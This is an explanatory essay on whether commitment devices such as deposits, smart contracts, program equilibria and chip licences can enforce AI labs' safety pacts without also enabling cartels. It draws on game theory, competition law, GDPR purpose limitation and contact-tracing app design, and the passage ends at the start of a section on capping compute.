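# Commitment devices that can enforce AI safety terms but not market terms

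## Why one commitment device can serve a safety pact or a cartel

A commitment device is any arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, so that others can rely on the promise. Examples include rental deposits, contracts that a court will enforce, and escrow accounts, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Social scientists study these devices to understand a common problem: rational parties often fail to make a bargain that would benefit them all because none can be sure the others will keep it.

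Companies that develop advanced AI might each accept a limit on how capable their next model may be, or a test before release, if their rivals did the same. Promises of this kind, meant to reduce the risk of harm from AI, are safety terms. But the companies also sell competing products, and they could use the same commitment device to enforce a market term, which is a promise between competitors about price, output, customers or territories. Competition law forbids most such promises because they harm customers. A purpose-limited device would enforce only terms that serve a stated purpose. Whether anyone can build one for AI safety depends first on how much the two kinds of promise have in common, and in game theory they are nearly identical.

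### Two dilemmas, one contract

In this example, two AI companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down for safety and racing ahead. Each cell shows illustrative scores for A and then B, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, scoring 8 instead of 6 if B slows and 3 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 3 each, although both would have preferred to slow together and score 6 each.

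Two sellers of similar products, C and D, can each hold an agreed high price or undercut it. The numbers here are profits in millions of dollars.

| | D holds the price | D undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| C holds the price | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| C undercuts | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

These numbers are ten times those in the first table, and the same reasoning applies. Each seller does better by undercutting, whatever the other does, so each earns 30 million instead of 60 million, and their customers benefit.

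Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), used the term for the AI industry because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. The structure is morally neutral, and ordinary trade contains the same temptation as a cartel. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, so each is tempted to accept the other's cap without handing over their own.

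The scores in the race table are a judgement about what the companies want, and they could be wrong. If A feared an accident so much that it scored racing alone at only 5, it would slow whenever it expected B to slow, and would need reassurance about B more than a penalty for racing. The table shows the harder case for a safety pact, in which each company would break the pact even if it were sure the other would keep it.

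A deposit solves both dilemmas. Suppose A and B each hand over a deposit worth 3 points and forfeit it if they race. If the other company slows, racing now yields 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 for slowing. If the other company races, racing yields 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than the 1 for slowing. Each company therefore does better by slowing, whatever the other does. C and D can do the same with deposits of 30 million dollars each. Undercutting alone then earns 50 million, less than the 60 million each earns when both keep prices high, and undercutting together earns nothing.

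In general, the deposit has to exceed what a party gains by cheating, which is 2 points in the first table and 20 million dollars in the second. It has to be larger if cheating is detected only some of the time. If cheating is detected half the time, a company that cheats loses an average of 2 points from a 4-point deposit, so the deposit would have to be more than 4 points.

A deposit works by changing what a party wants to do. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish such "soft" devices from "hard" ones that take an option away, as an invading general does by burning the boats. They also point out that a promise has to be conditional to solve the prisoner's dilemma. If a company bound itself to slow down whatever happened, its rival could score 8 points by not slowing, leaving the company with 1. If the company binds itself to slow if and only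 if its rival does, the rival scores 6 by slowing and 3 by not slowing. US states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact make a similar conditional promise, to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

Neither table includes payoffs for anyone outside the deal. The safety pact may spare the public a disaster, and the cartel costs customers money, but the deposit's size depends only on the two parties' payoffs. A contract that works for A and B therefore also works for C and D.

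### How a smart contract enforces a promise

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules without a court. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. As Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, explains, no single user controls the ledger, and altering an entry is very hard once the network has confirmed it. A smart contract has the same permanence, and that is its attraction for parties who distrust each other. For the two AI companies it would work like this:

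1. Each company transfers a stake to the contract. The stake is the money or rights that a party loses if it breaks the agreement, and from this point neither company can take it back except under the contract's rules.
2. An oracle reports what happened. An oracle is a source that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world. Here it might be an auditor who signs a monthly statement on whether either company has trained a model beyond the agreed limit.
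3. The program applies its rule to the report: if the auditor reports a breach by A, A's stake is forfeit.
4. The program pays out. A company that kept to the limit gets its stake back at the end of the term. A forfeited stake can go to the other company, to a charity, or to an address from which nobody can recover it.

If the forfeited stake goes to the rival, the rival profits from a false report of a violation and has a reason to bribe the auditor. A programmer could turn the arrangement into a cartel just by replacing "trained a model beyond the limit" with "sold below the agreed price" and finding an oracle for prices.

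The weak point of smart contracts is their oracles, which supply them with facts from outside. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, and that smart contracts can't be applied to them without a reliable digital connection to those facts. That connection is harder to provide for safety terms than for market terms. Checking a safety term can require knowing how much computing power a company used on a model inside a private data centre, or testing carefully how capable the model is, whereas the price of a subscription is on a public web page. A general-purpose device might well work for a cartel before it worked for a safety pact.

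A judge will not order a seller to honour a price-fixing agreement, so cartels cannot use ordinary contracts, the most common commitment device. In that sense the courts already run a purpose-limited device, since they enforce a very wide range of promises but refuse to enforce others. Smart contracts lack this safeguard. Schrepel notes that automatic execution takes an agreement out of the reach of judicial checks for mistake, fraud, duress and illegality. The authorities can still raid offices and fine the cartel's members, but only after the program has carried out the agreement.

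### AI systems and chips as enforcers

A program of fixed rules is poorly suited to applying a phrase such as "adequate safeguards". AI systems could help as monitors, acting as oracles that read a company's logs and report breaches, or as judges that decide whether a disputed act broke a loosely worded promise. A company could also appoint an AI system as its delegate, giving it authority over some decision and irrevocable instructions to follow the agreement.

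Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a version of the judge for a future in which AI systems bargain with one another. The systems may be too opaque for any of them to read another's intentions, so they jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them has. Because they all watch the construction, none can secretly bias the arbitrator. It might punish systems that break their promises, or only certify in advance which promises are sincere.

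Leskelä acknowledges that such an arbitrator would be expensive, perhaps more so than the deals it made possible are worth. It might also be unable to understand a complex mind, despite its superior intelligence. After years of effort, researchers still could not explain most of the activity in the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. An arbitrator would have to rely partly on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

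A simpler flaw of delegates is that they bind a company only as long as it cannot replace them. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment consists of changes to an agent's internal parameters, the user can escape it by switching the agent off.

Limits built into chips are a hard device in Dafoe and colleagues' sense. A processor might stop after a set amount of work unless it receives a fresh cryptographic licence, with the parties agreeing in advance on who issues licences and when. Breaking the promise would then mean defeating the lock, and the parties would need no stake. Dafoe and colleagues name trusted hardware and smart contracts among the technologies that could allow binding agreements without a central authority. They also mention tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of self-driving cars, which make a report believable but leave enforcement to others. But somebody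 has to choose the limit at which a chip stops, and that could be companies worried about a dangerous model or companies that rent out computing power and want it to be scarce.

One property Leskelä looks for in a commitment device is "general programmability", meaning that it suits a wide range of promises and contracts. This is useful for bargaining between AI systems, but a purpose-limited device has to give up some of that generality.

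### What game theory proves about unrestricted devices

Game theorists have worked out exactly how much a fully programmable device can achieve, using a model in which players submit computer programs instead of moves. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to Howard in 1988 and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Each player's program takes the text of the other player's program as input and chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

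Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, slow; otherwise, race." The texts match, so both companies slow and score 6. If A instead submits a program that always races, the texts no longer match, so B's program races too and A scores 3. Any other change to the text triggers the same response, so neither company gains by deviating. They cooperate even though they play the game only once, with no court and no reputation at stake. C and D could submit the same program with "slow" replaced by "hold the price" and "race" replaced by "undercut".

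Tennenholtz went on to show that full cooperation is one case among many. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, whose work Leskelä cites as a generalisation of conditional commitment, proved what they called a commitment folk theorem. ("Folk theorem" is the traditional name for results showing that players who meet repeatedly can sustain many different outcomes. This one needs no repetition.) It covers two-player games in which each player may make a voluntary commitment that depends on the other's commitment. With suitable devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

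- The pair is feasible. Some combination of actions, or some lottery over combinations, produces it.
- The pair is individually rational. Each player gets at least as much as it could secure for itself if the other player did its worst.

In the race table, a company can always secure 3 by racing. Commitments can therefore achieve any feasible pair of average scores that gives both companies at least 3, including some very lopsided pairs. Suppose A is the stronger bargainer. Both companies commit to act on a random draw from one to ten that neither can rig. If the number is one to six, A races while B slows; if it is seven to ten, both slow. A's average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. Each company also commits to race if the other has not signed the same terms. B gains nothing by refusing, since it would still score no more than 3. The sellers could use the same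 lottery to split their profits 72 million to 30 million.

A commitment device makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both companies racing, at 3 points each, is also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that any equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that plays its old action regardless of the other programs.

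The theorem shows that an unrestricted device can support a very wide range of outcomes, with a floor under each party's payoff. It does not predict which outcome the parties will choose. The floor protects only the parties, so a deal that ruins their customers can meet the two conditions just as easily as one that averts a catastrophe.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. The parties must be able to write any conditional promise, each must be able to read the other's promise without error, and the promises must always take effect. A designer who wants a device to enforce fewer agreements can weaken these assumptions. For example, if the parties cannot express a condition about prices, the theorem no longer guarantees them a price agreement.

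Real programs would also need a more robust test than comparing texts, since two companies that wrote the same promise in slightly different words would end up racing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two alternatives. One program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The other cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. At ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations runs through 20 programs on average, ending with one that cooperates without simulating. Each program above it then cooperates in turn, back to the first.

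The simulating program is easy to write and works against opponents whose code is hard to interpret. With more than two players, however, it may never finish, because it has to start several simulations at once. This is a problem for an industry with at least four leading companies. A shared smart contract avoids it because all the parties rely on one program and don't have to simulate each other.

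### The safety proposal and the cartel forecast

Chan and colleagues apply the idea to AI development. They include commitment devices in what they call agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside AI agents, such as identity checks and communication protocols, that shape how agents deal with the world and with each other. One use they suggest is preventing a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices add up to a bad result for everyone. They argue that competitive pressure probably leads AI companies to invest too little in safety. Future agents that develop AI or run AI companies could commit not to build systems beyond certain capability thresholds "without sufficient safety guardrails", as long as others do the same.

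This is the contract between A and B, with agents in place of executives. Chan and colleagues offer it as an example of how such devices could be used, but they do not say who would measure capability or what would count as a sufficient guardrail. They do expect private firms to supply commitment devices without prompting, because people will pay for help in reaching agreements. They cite the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough others pledge. That demand would produce general-purpose devices, not ones specific to safety. Chan and colleagues also warn that better cooperation among agents could harm those outside the group, including people less able to use the technology.

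Schrepel, a competition lawyer, had described that danger in detail six years earlier. Schrepel starts from game theory, which calls a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements and noncooperative if they cannot. Cartels have been playing a noncooperative game because courts will not enforce their agreements, so they have relied on trust and the threat of a price war. A smart contract could make their agreements binding and the game cooperative.

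Schrepel's article illustrates this with several scenarios. In one, five companies divide a market and use smart contracts to check that none sells in another's territory. In a second, five companies upload their selling prices automatically, so each can see at once if another has cut its price. In a third, four companies each pay ten tokens into a common pot, which a smart contract shares out according to how well each has behaved, and a member that deviates has to pay in more. This third scenario is the deposit contract from the sellers' table. It suits a cartel better than a price war, which hurts every member, because only the cheat loses a deposit.

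The technology could also weaken leniency programmes, one of the authorities' main tools against cartels. Under these programmes, the first member to confess escapes some or all of the penalty. This deliberately puts the cartel into a prisoner's dilemma, because each member fears that another will confess first. Schrepel cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that show how heavily authorities depend on leniency. Leniency applications brought to light up to 80 percent of cartel cases in the European Union, and investigations helped by a leniency applicant produced over 90 percent of the penalties that the US Department of Justice obtained. A smart contract gives members more reason to trust each other. On a private blockchain, it can also limit how much of the record each member sees, so that none has much evidence to offer.

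The cartels in Schrepel's scenarios are hypothetical, and Schrepel called the use of blockchains for collusion a field still to be explored. The evidence comes from ordinary cartels. Studies suggested that authorities had caught between 10 and 33 percent of them since the Second World War, that about half broke up over internal conflicts, and that cartels with more elaborate internal rules lasted longer. From this, Schrepel predicted in 2019 that blockchains would make cartels more numerous and more profitable, though not necessarily longer-lived, and that leniency applications might fall. These predictions assume that smart contracts would help cartels in the same way good internal rules had.

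There are reasons to discount the forecasts a little, and Schrepel gives some of them himself. A smart contract cannot adjust to market changes that its programmers did not foresee, and successful cartels have had to adjust. If the members leave the difficult clauses to human judgement, they lose the certainty that drew them to the contract. Schrepel also assumes that a cheat's extra sales would show up on the blockchain, which is true only if the cheat records them. A seller could defeat the contract by hiding discounts from the oracle, just as an AI company could by hiding a training run. So the cartel is no harder to build than the safety pact, and for terms about published prices it is probably easier.

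Researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems regard the abilities that help parties cooperate as dual-use, meaning that they serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. Leskelä points out that commitments make agreements more stable but also make threats more believable. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, makes the same point about punishment and about understanding what others think. Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason to object to, and the unit adds that there is "not really any clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion".

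Dafoe and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do good overall. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, whereas gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also ask whether devices that need every party's consent, as a legal contract does, might favour cooperation over coercion. That seems plausible for threats, since few people would agree to be threatened. But requiring consent doesn't prevent cartels, because the members all consent and their victims' consent isn't required. The argument about widely shared gains also applies poorly to a device that only a handful of large companies can use.

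### The parts a designer can restrict

If the logic of commitment is the same for a safety pact and a cartel, the device itself has to be designed to enforce only the pact. A designer can adjust four parts. The first is the language in which parties write their terms, because a contract that cannot refer to a price cannot set one directly. The second is what the device can observe, since a rule about sales cannot be enforced without an oracle that reports sales. The third is the penalty. A stake too small to outweigh the profit from undercutting will not sustain a cartel, but it may also be too small to sustain a safety pact. The fourth is a gatekeeper, a person or an AI system that examines proposed terms and can refuse them, as a judge refuses to enforce a price-fixing contract.

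These choices became practical in September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development of their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Shortly before, Anthropic had called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Any such mechanism would be a commitment device among direct competitors. Within a week of the labs' endorsement, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

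## Stating the purpose and what data protection teaches about keeping to it

The designer of a commitment device has to write down what it is for before restricting any part of it, because otherwise nobody can say whether a particular clause, data feed or penalty goes beyond that purpose. If the purpose is "to promote AI safety", two companies that agree to double their prices can argue that more expensive models will have fewer users and so less misuse. But a price agreement clearly falls outside a purpose such as "to keep each member's largest training run below an agreed amount of computing power until an independent laboratory has finished an agreed set of tests".

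Data protection lawyers have long experience of writing purposes and holding organisations to them. Personal data is like a commitment device in that whoever has it for one use can easily put it to another. A hospital's address list would serve a debt collector just as well. Under the European rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. PANELFIT, a European project that produced guidance on data protection, explains the rule as a limit on the power that organisations gain over people by holding their data. An organisation may use that power only for the legitimate purposes it has declared.

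### The rule in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(2) makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply.

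The most detailed guidance on wording a purpose comes from the Article 29 Working Party (2013), a body of the EU's data protection authorities, in an opinion issued under the directive that the GDPR later replaced. The Working Party wanted a purpose to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell which uses it covers. A summary for companies, WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), lists "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research" among the descriptions to avoid, and recommends breaking a general purpose into sub-purposes. "AI safety" is about as broad as "IT-security" and would fail for the same reason. The Working Party also took "legitimate" to mean lawful under the law as a whole, not only data protection law, so describing an unlawful purpose precisely would not make it legitimate.

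Data is often useful for things that nobody foresaw when collecting it, and the Working Party presented purpose limitation as a compromise between predictability and flexibility. Some reuse is allowed if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR gives five things for an organisation to consider:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
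- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

A gym might record its members' heart rates to adjust its exercise machines. It could probably also use the readings to find faulty machines, since the purposes are closely linked, members would expect it, and it does them no harm. Selling the readings to a life insurer would fail on almost every count, since members would not expect it, the data concerns their health, and some could pay more for insurance. Using the readings to decide when to open the gym lies in between, and removing the names would make it easier to justify. Article 6(4) attaches no weights to the five considerations. The gym applies them first, and a regulator may later disagree. A human reviewer is much better suited to this kind of judgement than a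 smart contract.

An organisation can also avoid the compatibility test by getting the person's consent to the new purpose or by relying on a law that permits it. In its opinion, the Article 29 Working Party insisted that an organisation could not make an incompatible use lawful just by finding a new legal ground for it, such as a contract with the person, and it objected to a draft of the GDPR that would have broadly allowed this. The final text kept the exceptions for consent and legislation, and both matter for commitment devices.

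### Amendments since 2025

The EU has not changed these rules yet, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and the two institutions can then negotiate a final text.

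The main change to purpose limitation is to an exception for research. Under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics or public-interest archives already does not count as incompatible with the original purpose. Under a June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), such reuse would count as compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4), as long as the organisation applied appropriate safeguards. The draft leaves the five considerations unchanged for other kinds of reuse.

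Much then depends on what counts as research. The EDPB, the board of data protection authorities that succeeded the Working Party, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, supported a common definition because it would make the law more certain (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *EU Regulators Issue Opinion on Revisions of GDPR and Other Data Laws*, they asked for the definition to require that research follow a systematic method, be independent and produce transparent, verifiable results. They also wanted mentions of innovation and commercial interests removed from the definition itself.

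EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, is more worried. It argues that the proposals together weaken purpose limitation, because an organisation could more easily present its reuse of data as research or AI work. The Council's October position does give AI development special attention. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes it as clarifying the lawful grounds for using personal data in AI training. Rudl writes that companies could rely on their own "legitimate interest" to use data this way, subject to people's right to object.

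The United Kingdom has already changed its version of the GDPR. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including safeguarding children, collecting tax and complying with a legal obligation. A company still has to assess compatibility for commercial reuse outside the list. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* points out that a minister can expand the list by regulation, which makes it harder for people to foresee how others may use their data.

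Once the law favours a category of purpose, everyone has a reason to claim it. If a device enforced only safety terms, a cartel would describe its terms as safety terms, just as an advertiser might describe its data mining as research. The European authorities responded to this problem by attaching conditions that an outsider can check, which would work here too. For example, a pause in development could count as a safety term only if someone independent of the companies runs tests during it and publishes the results. The British list raises a different worry about who can add to it, as would an allowlist of contract terms.

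### Purposes kept by promise and by design

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes it was not set up to serve. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database, began operating in 2003 to help work out which country was responsible for an asylum claim. In 2015 police gained access to it for investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, under legislation the EU had passed in the ordinary way.

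In Singapore the change took less than a year. The government launched a contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and kept received codes for 25 days. Users who caught Covid-19 uploaded their stored codes to the health ministry, which had issued them and could match them to phone numbers. In June 2020 the minister Vivian Balakrishnan assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives them a general power to demand data.

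Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of that law when he gave the assurance, and that the police had used the power in a murder investigation. By then, more than three quarters of residents had joined. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The promise had been sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but the ministry could identify people's contacts, and an older law already entitled the police to whatever the ministry could find out.

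A group of mostly European researchers published a different design in early April 2020, called DP-3T (Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). Google and Apple announced a very similar system on 10 April and released it on 20 May. It works like this:

1. Each phone generates random secret keys. From these it derives codes that change every few minutes, and it broadcasts them over Bluetooth.
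2. Nearby phones store the codes they receive.
3. A user who tests positive can upload their own phone's recent keys. The phone does not upload the codes it received from others.
4. Every other phone downloads the uploaded keys, works out which codes they would have produced, and looks for those codes in its own store. If it finds enough of them, it warns its owner.

The health authority's server never receives a list of contacts, so nobody can read a population's contacts from a central record. With a court order, the police could get the keys of infected users from the server, but they could not work out from these who had met whom. Anyone who had placed Bluetooth receivers around a city could still use the published keys to follow an infected person from one receiver to the next, and the police could still examine a seized phone.

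The health authorities could not study the contacts either. Some epidemiologists had wanted to use them to map outbreaks, but a record good enough for that would also have helped detectives. The designer of a purpose-limited device faces the same choice, and will sometimes have to give up a useful safety function because the feature behind it would also help a cartel.

Somebody also has to keep a design unchanged. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the official contact-tracing app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to share a history of the venues they had visited. Their terms forbade apps that used their system from collecting location data. The restriction held because the two firms controlled the phones' operating systems and refused to relax it, though they could have.

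Luca, a German app that recorded visits to restaurants and other venues, had both legal and technical restrictions on its data, but the data was still misused. German law allowed the visitor lists to be used only to trace infections, and the app encrypted them so that reading one required the cooperation of both the venue and the local health office. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall at a restaurant. The health office reported an infection that had not happened, the restaurant released its list, and the police contacted 21 people from it. The encryption worked as intended, but like a smart contract that relies on an oracle, it depended on a true report from outside, and the health office made a false one so that the list could be used for another purpose.

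### Software that checks purposes

Data cannot always be left out, so computer scientists have also tried to build systems that hold the data and check the purpose of each request. Agrawal, Kiernan, Srikant and Xu proposed one in *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), named after the doctors' oath. For each type of data, the database stores the purposes it may serve, who may use it for each purpose, who outside the organisation may receive it, and how long to keep it. Every query must include a purpose. In an online bookshop, a query marked "delivery" could return a customer's address, while a query marked "recommendations" could return only past purchases. The proposal included a detector for queries that look odd for their stated purpose, such as a customer service request for every email address in the shop.

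Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) developed this into purpose-based access control. They arranged purposes in a tree, with "marketing" above "marketing by email", so that a customer can allow a general purpose but forbid a specific one beneath it. When an employee requests data, the software compares their stated purpose with those the customer has allowed and forbidden. It can also check that the purpose fits the employee's job, so a warehouse worker can't claim to be doing the accounts. A delivery clerk could still look up an address for a delivery and then pass it to a burglar.

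A system can rely less on what people say if it treats a purpose as a procedure that someone has to complete. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) represents each purpose as a workflow (a set of tasks with rules about their order), and the purpose is achieved when the workflow ends successfully. The software checks whether this user may perform this action on this data for this purpose, and whether the purpose is still achievable.

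The second check would be useful in a safety device. Suppose the purpose of a pause is to allow independent tests, and the workflow is to stop training, test the model, publish the results and resume. If the companies have not appointed a laboratory, or no laboratory has the access it needs, they cannot complete the workflow. The device should then not enforce the pause, because a pause without tests only keeps new products off the market.

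### When one action fits two purposes

Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) asks the more basic question of what it means for an action to be for a purpose. For instance, US health privacy rules let hospital staff use medical records for treatment but not for gossip, and an auditor has to tell whether someone looked at a record for one or the other. An earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), answers that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning how to achieve that purpose.

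The 2012 paper makes this precise with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions. The model lists the situations a person can face, the actions available in each, the chance of each result, and a score for how well each result serves the purpose. An action is for the purpose if it belongs to a plan that earns the highest expected score and has no steps that add nothing to that score. An auditor can then compare a log of a person's actions with these plans. If the log fits none of them, the person was not acting only for that purpose. If it fits one, the audit is inconclusive, because the same actions may fit a plan for something else.

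Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and its rivals have offered to delay theirs for six months if it does the same. The table uses made-up numbers to score the company's three possible plans by how much each reduces the risk of harm and how much it adds to the company's profit. A delay can add to profit because it lets every company keep selling its existing models without new competition.

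| Plan | Reduction in risk (points) | Extra profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, without tests | 2 | 30 |
| Delay and run safety tests | 7 | 22 |

The company's best plan is to delay its release whether it cares only about safety or only about profit, but in the first case it would run the tests and in the second it would skip them to save 8 million dollars. An auditor who sees only the delay therefore can't tell whether safety or profit motivated it.

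The tests are more informative. If six months pass and the company runs none, the auditor can conclude that it was not acting only for safety. If it does run them, the log is consistent with the safety plan. But a company interested only in profit would also run the tests if it knew an auditor would look, because it would still earn $22 million more than by releasing on schedule. The audit therefore doesn't reveal the company's purpose, but it is still useful because it pushes the company to run tests that raise the reduction in risk from 2 points to 7.

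The result also depends on the auditor's scores. An auditor who believed the tests were useless would give both delays the same safety score, treat testing as redundant, and pass the company that ran no tests. This method requires someone independent of the companies to estimate how much each safety measure achieves, and people disagree about that.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing also surveyed people on how they use the word "purpose". The answers fitted the planning account better than an alternative in which an action is for any purpose it furthers. So a welcome side effect isn't a purpose. If a company delayed for safety and happened to earn an extra 22 million dollars, it did not delay for the money, but its customers lost just as much as if it had. A test of purpose, such as the "exclusive purpose" test in a US Senate bill, may therefore allow an honestly motivated pact that still costs customers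 a lot of money.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Data protection mostly restrains an organisation that holds data about other people, who have a reason to object if the organisation misuses it. Under the GDPR they can ask to see their data, complain to a regulator and claim compensation. TraceTogether's users objected as soon as they learned that the police could access their data, and the law changed within a month. In a cartel, however, every party to the agreement wants the misuse. The customers who pay the higher prices are outside the agreement and may never find out why they rose, particularly if the terms are stored on a private blockchain.

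The GDPR lets people consent to their data being used for a new purpose, which makes sense because they are the ones at risk. If the members of a safety pact could add a new purpose by unanimous agreement, they would be accepting a risk on behalf of their customers. A purpose-limited device therefore needs a stricter rule than the GDPR's, under which the members can never widen the purpose by themselves, even if they all agree.

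DP-3T also had cooperative users. People who installed the app wanted warnings about infections and had no reason to use its codes for secret messages. Cartel members would look for ways around a restriction, and would have the money and skill to find them. They could also avoid the restricted device and fix their prices with an ordinary smart contract. Restricting the safety device only ensures that it doesn't help them, which matters most if they would struggle to set up another device, for instance because no other oracle has access to their data centres.

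In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose a form of purpose limitation that comes closer to the cartel problem. They start from a gap in the GDPR, which protects personal data but often does not cover a model trained on it, because the finished model may not count as personal data. Suppose a clinic trains a model on recordings of consenting patients to detect psychiatric illness from a person's voice. An employer could later use the model to screen job applicants. The applicants' recordings were never in the training data, and the patients whose recordings were used may not be harmed. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require whoever trains a model to state its purpose beforehand and would restrict its training and later use to that purpose, under public oversight. Like PANELFIT, they see a trained model as a source of power over other people,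 including people who had no part in making it.

Like a cartel's customers, the job applicants are harmed by an arrangement between others, and nobody asked for their consent. So purpose limitation can protect people who have no relationship with the holder of a system. But the proposal relies on a public authority to complain on their behalf. It also suits a diagnostic model better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer could hardly list its purposes in advance. A fully programmable commitment device is hard to regulate for the same reason.

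The GDPR's accountability rule applies to commitment devices too, and matters more there. Nobody inside a cartel will complain about an improper term, so it would be unwise to enforce terms by default until someone proves them improper. Before the device enforces a term, the members should have to show which stated purpose it serves and how. They should have to show this to someone who doesn't profit from the answer, because letting a group of competitors judge its own terms, as the gym judges its own reuse of data, would be far too generous.

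The lesson of DP-3T applies only when the misuse needs something that the intended use does not. DP-3T's designers could block the police without blocking the warnings because only the police needed a central record of who had met whom. A device for safety terms can likewise leave out price data, since checking a limit on training does not require knowing what a subscription costs. But designers cannot separate the two uses when the safety term itself has the effect a cartel wants. In the example of the delayed release, the companies earned their extra profit from the delay alone, so a device that could not enforce the delay could not enforce the safety pact either.

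## Choosing a safety limit that does not also fix output

A commitment device for a safety pact has to enforce some limit on AI development, and some limits harm customers much more than others. A limit can restrict how much the companies sell today, or it can leave current products alone and slow the arrival of better ones. A numerical example of a small market shows how much the harm to customers depends on which limit is chosen.

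### Two companies and one market

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, sell identical subscriptions. If they sell Q million subscriptions between them, the price is 120 − Q dollars a month. Serving customers costs nothing, so each company earns the price times its sales.

Each company decides how much to sell, taking its rival's sales as given. If B sells 40 million subscriptions, A earns q × (80 − q) million dollars a month from selling q million, which is highest at q = 40. The same is true for B, so each sells 40 million at $40 and earns $1,600 million. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

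As a cartel, the companies would sell 60 million in total, because that brings in the most money. Each would sell 30 million at $60 and earn $1,800 million. If A secretly undercut B and sold 45 million, the price would fall to $45, and A would earn $2,025 million while B earned only $1,350 million. A would gain $225 million this way, so a deposit slightly larger than that would deter cheating if the device always detected it.

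The cartel costs customers far more than it earns its members. Economists measure customers' benefit as the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. The cartel reduces that benefit from $3,200 million a month to $1,800 million. Customers therefore lose $1,400 million, while the companies together gain only $400 million. The remaining $1,000 million is the value of the 20 million subscriptions that the cartel does not sell.

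### Capping total compute

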